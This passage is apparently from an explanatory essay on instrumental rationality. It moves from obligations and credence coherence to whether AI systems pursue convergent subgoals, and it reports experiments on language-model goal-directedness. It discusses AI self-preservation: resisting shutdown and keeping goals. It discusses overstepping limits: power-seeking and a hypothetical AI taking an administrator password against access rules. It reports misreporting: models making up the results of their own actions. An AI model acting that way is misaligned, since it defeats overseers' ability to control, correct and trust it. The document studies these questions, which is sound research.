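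Kiesewetter relies on the stricter principle that if someone ought to do one thing and ought to do another, they can do both. Procrastinate can't both accept and decline. He could make one of his obligations disappear, but he couldn't fulfil both. Kiesewetter concludes that the case doesn't refute the principle that people ought to take the necessary means to what they ought to do. White (2016), in *Transmission Failures*, replies that we should not accept the stricter principle without qualification.

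Jackson and Pargetter can say that one obligation comes from comparing everything Procrastinate could do between now and the deadline, and the other from comparing only accepting with declining. This makes the conflict less strange, but it doesn't settle which obligation he should act on this afternoon.

Holly Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel avoid the conflict by starting with what the agent can do immediately. Goldman also saw that treating present faults as fixed leads to bad advice. She imagined a driver, Jones, behind a slow lorry in a tunnel. Jones is about to change lanes illegally and without accelerating, which will disrupt the traffic. Since she is going to change lanes, it seems she should accelerate. But since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems she should stay in her lane. If she did both, she would drive into the lorry.

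The natural solution is that Jones should not treat anything she can control right now as fixed. Goldman came to focus on what an agent would do later if she now wanted to do it, and a family of views called securitism has developed this idea. On this view, Procrastinate should accept the review if something he could do or decide today, such as promising a draft by Monday or making an if-then plan, would lead him to write it, and he should do that too. Otherwise, he should decline.

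Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view with two kinds of "ought". His practical "ought" takes a person's shortcomings into account, and may recommend a wrong act now if it will prevent her from doing something worse later. So we can advise Procrastinate to decline while still blaming him for being someone who wouldn't write the review. By the wider standard of instrumental rationality, he should act on an honest estimate of what he will do, because that standard depends on his beliefs and a false belief in his own reliability would mislead him.

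### Does it help to move closer to the ideal?

The angry squash player whom Smith and Tubert discuss is in a similar position to Procrastinate, because she would probably hit her opponent if she walked over to shake hands. Suppose that shaking hands is worth 10, leaving the court is worth 6 and hitting him is worth −50. If p is the probability that she would keep her temper, walking over is worth 10p − 50(1 − p), which is more than 6 only if p is above about 93 per cent. She should therefore leave even if she is fairly sure that she would keep her temper.

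Unlike Procrastinate, who could write the review if he chose to, she may be unable to stop herself once she is face to face with her opponent. If so, even a possibilist can advise her to leave, because she cannot walk over and calmly shake hands.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result in economics in 1956. If one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Likewise, the squash player can't be calm, so she shouldn't copy what a calm person would do.

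Julia Staffel asks when being closer to the ideal helps. In the University of Colorado Boulder's *Philosopher explores what it means to be imperfectly rational* (2021), she gives the example of a job application, where the runner-up gets none of the benefits. Learning a language is different, because every improvement is useful. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2020), she argues that making credences more rational is more like learning a language, since less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

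Suppose Ines's credences in rain and no rain on race day add up to 1.1. The table compares them with two revisions. Each sure loss comes from buying one ticket that pays $100 if it rains and another that pays $100 if it doesn't, at the prices her credences make acceptable. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't).

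| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Sure loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | $10 | 0.410 | 0.610 |
| 0.57 | 0.47 | $4 | 0.406 | 0.606 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | $0 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The first revision leaves her incoherent, but it is an improvement in every column. Becoming coherent would not guarantee such an improvement. If she adopted credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain, she would be perfectly coherent, but her inaccuracy if it rained would rise to 1.805.

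It doesn't follow that she should form new beliefs as an ideal agent would. *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (Staffel 2017) points out that real people who decide what to do by ideal rules may do terribly, and shows that ideal rules for revising credences don't always serve them best either. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) finds that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, can make an incoherent agent less coherent, depending on what she observes.

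For example, suppose Ines has a credence of 0.2 that the forecast will include a storm warning and 0.8 that it won't. Her credences in the four combinations of forecast and weather are:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Storm warning | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| No storm warning | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The credences in the top row should add up to 0.2, but they add up to 0.3. If she hears a warning and updates by dividing each of them by 0.2, she ends up with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.75 in no rain, which is far less coherent than before. If she hears no warning, she divides the bottom row by 0.8 and gets 0.375 and 0.625, which are perfectly coherent. She follows the same rule in both cases, but how rational she seems afterwards depends on the forecast. She would do better to correct the top row before she listens.

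Checking for such mistakes takes effort, and Thorstad (2021) argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents often have to choose between ways of thinking that promote coherence and ways that promote accuracy. Ines might do better to look at a good forecast than to spend an afternoon reconciling her opinions about the weather.

Kim proposes a less demanding requirement: people's judgements should be coherent within each decision, relative to their goal in making it. He imagines Steve, who prefers seafood to steak when choosing a holiday but not when choosing lunch. Steve can meet this requirement in each decision even if his preferences in the two decisions don't fit together. Kim also allows for wider coherence, but treats it as a matter of degree. On this view, Ines has to make her beliefs about the form and the deadline fit her intention to run, but she doesn't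 have to reconcile her opinions about holidays until she is planning one.

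## If a subgoal would serve an AI system's goals, will the system pursue it?

Ines can know that filling in a form would get her into the marathon and still not fill it in. Bostrom's argument about AI systems assumes that failures like hers are uncommon. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, survival, resources, better technology and a few other things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

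Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that a subgoal would serve an agent's goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He thinks the second is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

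There is nothing irrational about leaving the bank alone, which makes this case very different from Ines's. Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a fault in its software, and an administrator's password would make the job easier. The system might not try to get the password for any of these reasons:

- It also has the goal of respecting the company's access rules.
- Getting the password would take longer than fixing the fault without it.
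- It doesn't notice that the password would help.
- It works out that asking for the password is the best next step, and then does something else.

An ideally rational system could decide not to ask for the password because of the rules or the time it would take. But a system that decided to ask and then didn't would be failing to pursue its own goal.

Thorstad adds that it matters how far an agent would go in seeking power. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone wants permanent control over humanity. Someone who argues that AI systems will probably cause a catastrophe by seeking power has to show that the systems would go as far as seeking permanent control.

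A common argument is that AI systems will lack the scruples that restrain most humans because they will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have. This argument works only if the systems care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world as a result.

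To show that an AI system won't inevitably pursue a subgoal that would serve its goals, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, although his instructions had mentioned neither.

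### An ideally rational agent with random desires

Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and because he might fail. Some people reply that the downsides of pursuing such things would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires.

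Gallow then asks what an agent, whom he calls Sia, would do if we knew that she was ideally rational but knew nothing about her desires. Her desires assign a number to every way the world might turn out, and he treats each number as a random draw. The draws are independent of one another, all have the same average, and are as likely to fall above that average by any given amount as below it.

If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. With three or more, she may be more likely to choose some than others. If each outcome includes the choice that led to it, her chance of choosing any given one of n options is at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is 25 per cent with three options and about 0.2 per cent with ten.

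One of the three biases Gallow finds is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome is worth whatever she assigns to that outcome. An option with four equally likely outcomes is worth their average, which is less likely to be extremely high or low. If the values of outcomes are normally distributed, the value of the uncertain option varies only half as much. The certain option is therefore more often the best or the worst of several.

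This is no reason to expect Sia to make herself more intelligent or gather resources. If anything, becoming more intelligent leaves more to chance, since she can't foresee what a smarter version of herself would choose.

She is also more likely to choose options that give her more choices later. Suppose she can have one of ten prizes, offered one per day, and each day she must take that day's prize or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she will take the first only one time in ten.

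Sia's third bias is towards keeping her desires, and it works in the same way. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between A and B, or change them, in which case she will choose A. She then has three possible futures, in which she keeps her desires and gets A, keeps them and gets B, or changes them and gets A. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she will keep her desires two times in three. This supports Bostrom's prediction that agents will tend to preserve their goals, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that dropped a goal would be making a mistake. Southan and colleagues deny that it would.

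An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice. Playing leads to more possible choices, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. He also points out that a bias can make a choice more likely without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either.

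Gallow assumes only for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random, because Bostrom's case relies on the idea that we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence. Gallow's results therefore count against that argument for catastrophe. They don't predict what trained systems will do, because developers train systems for particular tasks rather than giving them random desires.

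### Counting options

Other researchers have tried to prove that seeking power would serve most goals. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that move among a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. Roughly, if one move opens up at least as many possibilities as another, it is optimal for at least as many ways of distributing the rewards. In such models, being shut down is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most goals, an agent would resist being shut down, and they conjecture that it would also gather resources at the expense of others.

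Thorstad's best objection replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move around freely but never leave, and it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many goals as staying in the world.

If that prediction is sound, developers could make dangerous agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But a sensible agent might see little difference between counting sheep and being off. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will resist being shut down.

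### Weak, strict and absolute convergence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks Bostrom's idea contains an important truth. He too considers expected utility maximisers with random goals, but he assumes less about how chance selects the goals. The process must treat all outcomes alike, leave every kind of goal possible, and have no chance of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence, which apply whenever such an agent must choose between two situations:

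| Convergence | How likely is the agent to choose the more powerful situation? | A kind of power that has this strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least as likely as the other | Having at least as wide a range of prospects, whatever outcomes they involve |
| Strict | More likely | Having every prospect the other situation offers, and at least one more |
| Absolute | Certain, or as good as certain | Being able to improve on every prospect the other situation offers, whatever one's goals are |

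A prospect here is a set of outcomes with their probabilities. Having one extra prospect produces only strict convergence, because an agent might not care about it. Money or computing power could come close to producing absolute convergence, since an agent can use them for almost anything. An agent would also take some risk, if it were small enough, to gain power that produces absolute convergence.

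Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that survives can do nothing, and the world will then go on much as it would have without the agent. So by surviving, the agent can still get any outcome that its destruction would lead to, and usually others too.

The apparent conflict with Gallow arises because he and Tarsney describe outcomes differently. Gallow treats "the world goes on after Sia shuts down" and "the world goes on while Sia does nothing" as different outcomes, and Sia may prefer either. Tarsney treats them as the same outcome, which he admits is an idealisation. If outcomes always include the choice that led to them, no two options share an outcome, and the last two rows of the table can never apply. Expected utility theorists face the same problem when they decide how finely to describe the flat-hunter's options. Tarsney's description suits a system that cares only about results,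 while Gallow's also covers one that cares how it gets them.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power could predict, for any two situations, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving the rest at one-sixth each.

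An agent that likes every outcome except one can guarantee success in the first situation but has only a five-in-six chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a one-in-three chance in the first situation and a one-in-two chance in the second. Neither situation is more powerful for every agent, because agents that are easy to please need to avoid the worst outcome, while agents that are hard to please need to reach the best one.

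Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting them. It helps more if an agent has a good chance of being able to bring about nearly any outcome it likes. Nearly all agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to controlling everything, we may not be able to predict much about what an agent will do from the fact that power is useful.

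### What counts as promoting a goal?

On a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin says in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument therefore depends on what "promoting" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving the goal more likely, but this doesn't specify what to compare the action with.

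Comparing an action with doing nothing doesn't always show whether the action promotes a goal. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only by doing nothing. Doing nothing then promotes Artie's goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Comparing the action with not performing it has a different problem. Suppose emailing either the head of department or the dean would guarantee Artie the job, and Artie will email the dean if not the head of department. Emailing the head of department guarantees the job but doesn't make it more likely, since Artie would have got it anyway.

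Sharadin's solution is that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative. Emailing the head of department promotes Artie's goal compared with emailing the president of the college, who would turn Artie down, but not compared with emailing the dean.

The claim that gathering resources promotes almost any goal is therefore incomplete until we add what the agent would otherwise do. Gallow imagines a Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Buying a dairy might promote this goal compared with standing still, but not compared with walking to the shop. Sharadin concludes that both his account of promotion and its main rival undermine Bostrom's argument. He also thinks that any reasons to gather extreme amounts of resources are probably very weak.

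The milk example is persuasive because an agent can finish delivering a quart of milk. Bostrom's own example is an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, which could nearly always calculate more digits with more computers. This agent still has a reason to get more computers when we compare its actions one pair at a time, but the comparison shows that the reason depends on the goal having no natural end and on the agent having no other goal that getting the computers would damage.

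### Measuring goal-directedness

Gallow and Tarsney both stipulate that their agents always choose the best means, and researchers have begun to test whether language models do. If a model does badly at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as

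(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two blocks from a set of up to five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement contained random error. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average. If a model could average 17 by measuring as well as it can, but actually averages 16.5, it gains 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.75. A model that scores 1 can still fail to build the tallest possible tower, because perfect measurements of five blocks would give an average of 17.5.

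To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers had it estimate the height of one block in a separate task. They then used its errors to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block in the larger task. For a block 8 centimetres tall, a single measurement had a typical error of 0.8 centimetres. Averaging four measurements would halve that error, and averaging sixteen would reduce it to a quarter. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

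Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the results now describe early systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The models ranked in much the same order on each task. GPT-4o could build a given arrangement of blocks almost perfectly when that was its whole task, but it lost this advantage when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below what it could have built.

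A low score doesn't prove that a model was irrational. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with those goals might stop measuring for the same kind of reason that Thorstad doesn't rob banks. The score measures how much of a model's ability goes toward the goal in its instructions, whatever other goals it has.

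### Knowing what to do and not doing it

The failure is clearer when a model works out the right move and then makes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, found this in Gemma2 27B, a fairly small model from Google. Its goal was to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses, choosing from a row of buttons that gave different average rewards.

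A good way to do this is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, and press the button with the highest score. The bonus stops a player from settling for the first decent button. The researchers asked the model to write out this rule, calculate the scores and act on them.

The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the button that had scored highest among those it had already tried. The model had the goal, had just worked out the means and was free to use them, so this is much like the goal neglect that Duncan found in people who could state a rule they weren't following.

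The result also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. A model that can state the correct reasons for not harming people might not act on those reasons when it has a task to finish.

Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller Gemma2 models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that turn out well. After training, the smallest model tried more of the buttons and lost less reward, though it still explored too little. The 27B model came close to the best possible play without this training when the researchers had it try every button once at the start, so its main problem seems to have been failing to try buttons it knew nothing about.

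### Mistaken beliefs and useless keys

A model that chooses badly may also represent its situation inaccurately. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, which had to cross a grid of walls and open squares to reach a goal.

When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key in all 100 runs, so it reliably pursued a subgoal it needed. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, a model may pursue something because it is usually useful, even when it serves no purpose in the current task.

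They also trained small programs called probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases the model may have been pursuing its goal sensibly from mistaken beliefs, like Ines if she thought registration closed on Sunday. But some of the matches must be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and at least one is right on any map.

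### Splitting regret in two

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) separated mistaken or uncertain beliefs from failures to act on beliefs. They studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b on a single grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position.

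They could then calculate the model's regret, which is how much value it lost by not making the best move. Suppose it gives a 60 per cent chance to being in square X and a 40 per cent chance to being in square Y, and values three of its moves as follows:

| Move | Value if in X | Value if in Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Up | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Down | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the model knew where it was, it would go left in X and up in Y, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2 on average. If it doesn't know and goes down, which is worth 2, its regret is 9.2 − 2 = 7.2. Going left, which is worth 6, was the best it could do without knowing its position, so it lost 6 − 2 = 4 by not acting on its own beliefs and values. Okcu and colleagues call this part of the regret the belief-action gap. The other 9.2 − 6 = 3.2 is what it would have gained from knowing its position.

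They made this calculation twice for each decision. The first used the move the model chose when they made it answer at once, and the second used the move it chose after writing out its reasoning:

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing its position | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

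Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43 per cent, even though the estimate of the model's beliefs became less precise. So the model seems to have acted more consistently with its beliefs about the grid without those beliefs becoming clearer.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of the model's moves in new positions before reasoning, and 45 per cent afterwards. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent right. Part of the earlier gap may therefore come from a poor estimate of the model's values.

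Other results don't depend on those values. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted its reasoning at many points to see which move it favoured. It typically settled on its final move about halfway through. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the accuracy of its reports about its surroundings changed along with it only 14 times. So most of these changes, including many that made its choice worse, were not caused by the model learning or forgetting a fact about the grid.

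The model's written reasoning influenced its choice of move. The researchers inserted a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. When the model was less than 70 per cent confident in its final move, it always switched to the suggested move, and even at 95 per cent confidence or more it switched 62.5 per cent of the time. A neutral sentence changed its preference less than 10 per cent of the time.

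### From small models to day-long tasks

As of late 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These tasks involve many subgoals, such as finding the relevant files, running tests and fixing whatever problems the tests reveal. Suppose a task has 100 necessary steps and no chance to correct mistakes. To finish half of such tasks, a system would have to get each step right about 99.3 per cent of the time. Real tasks allow corrections, but a system that acted on its own conclusions as rarely as Gemma2 27B did would still fail to finish them.

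The rates found in small models therefore can't apply to these systems' ordinary work. Reasoning narrowed the gap in Okcu and colleagues' study, and Everitt and colleagues (2025) scored only models that weren't trained to reason at length. They also tried some models that were, but couldn't score them because those models often made up the results of their own actions.

A system can finish a task without using all of its abilities. It might deliver working software after running one test when it knew that ten would be better, just as a model can build a decent tower after measuring each block only once. Goal-directedness is scored relative to a system's own abilities, which have grown along with its performance, so a stronger system could finish much harder tasks and have the same score. Finding out whether stronger systems are more goal-directed would require tests that are difficult for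 the strongest systems and that measure their abilities separately. The four experimental studies tested much weaker models, and Schmied and colleagues expected their findings to hold for larger ones but did not check.

The experiments also gave models goals such as building a tower or reaching a square, and none offered a chance to gain lasting power or resources. They are evidence about whether a system takes steps towards the goal it is given, which is the part of Bostrom's inference that could fail if the system is imperfectly rational. If stronger systems act more reliably on their own reasoning, they become more like Sia in that respect. Whether such a system would take the administrator's password would then depend mostly on how much it cared about the access rules.
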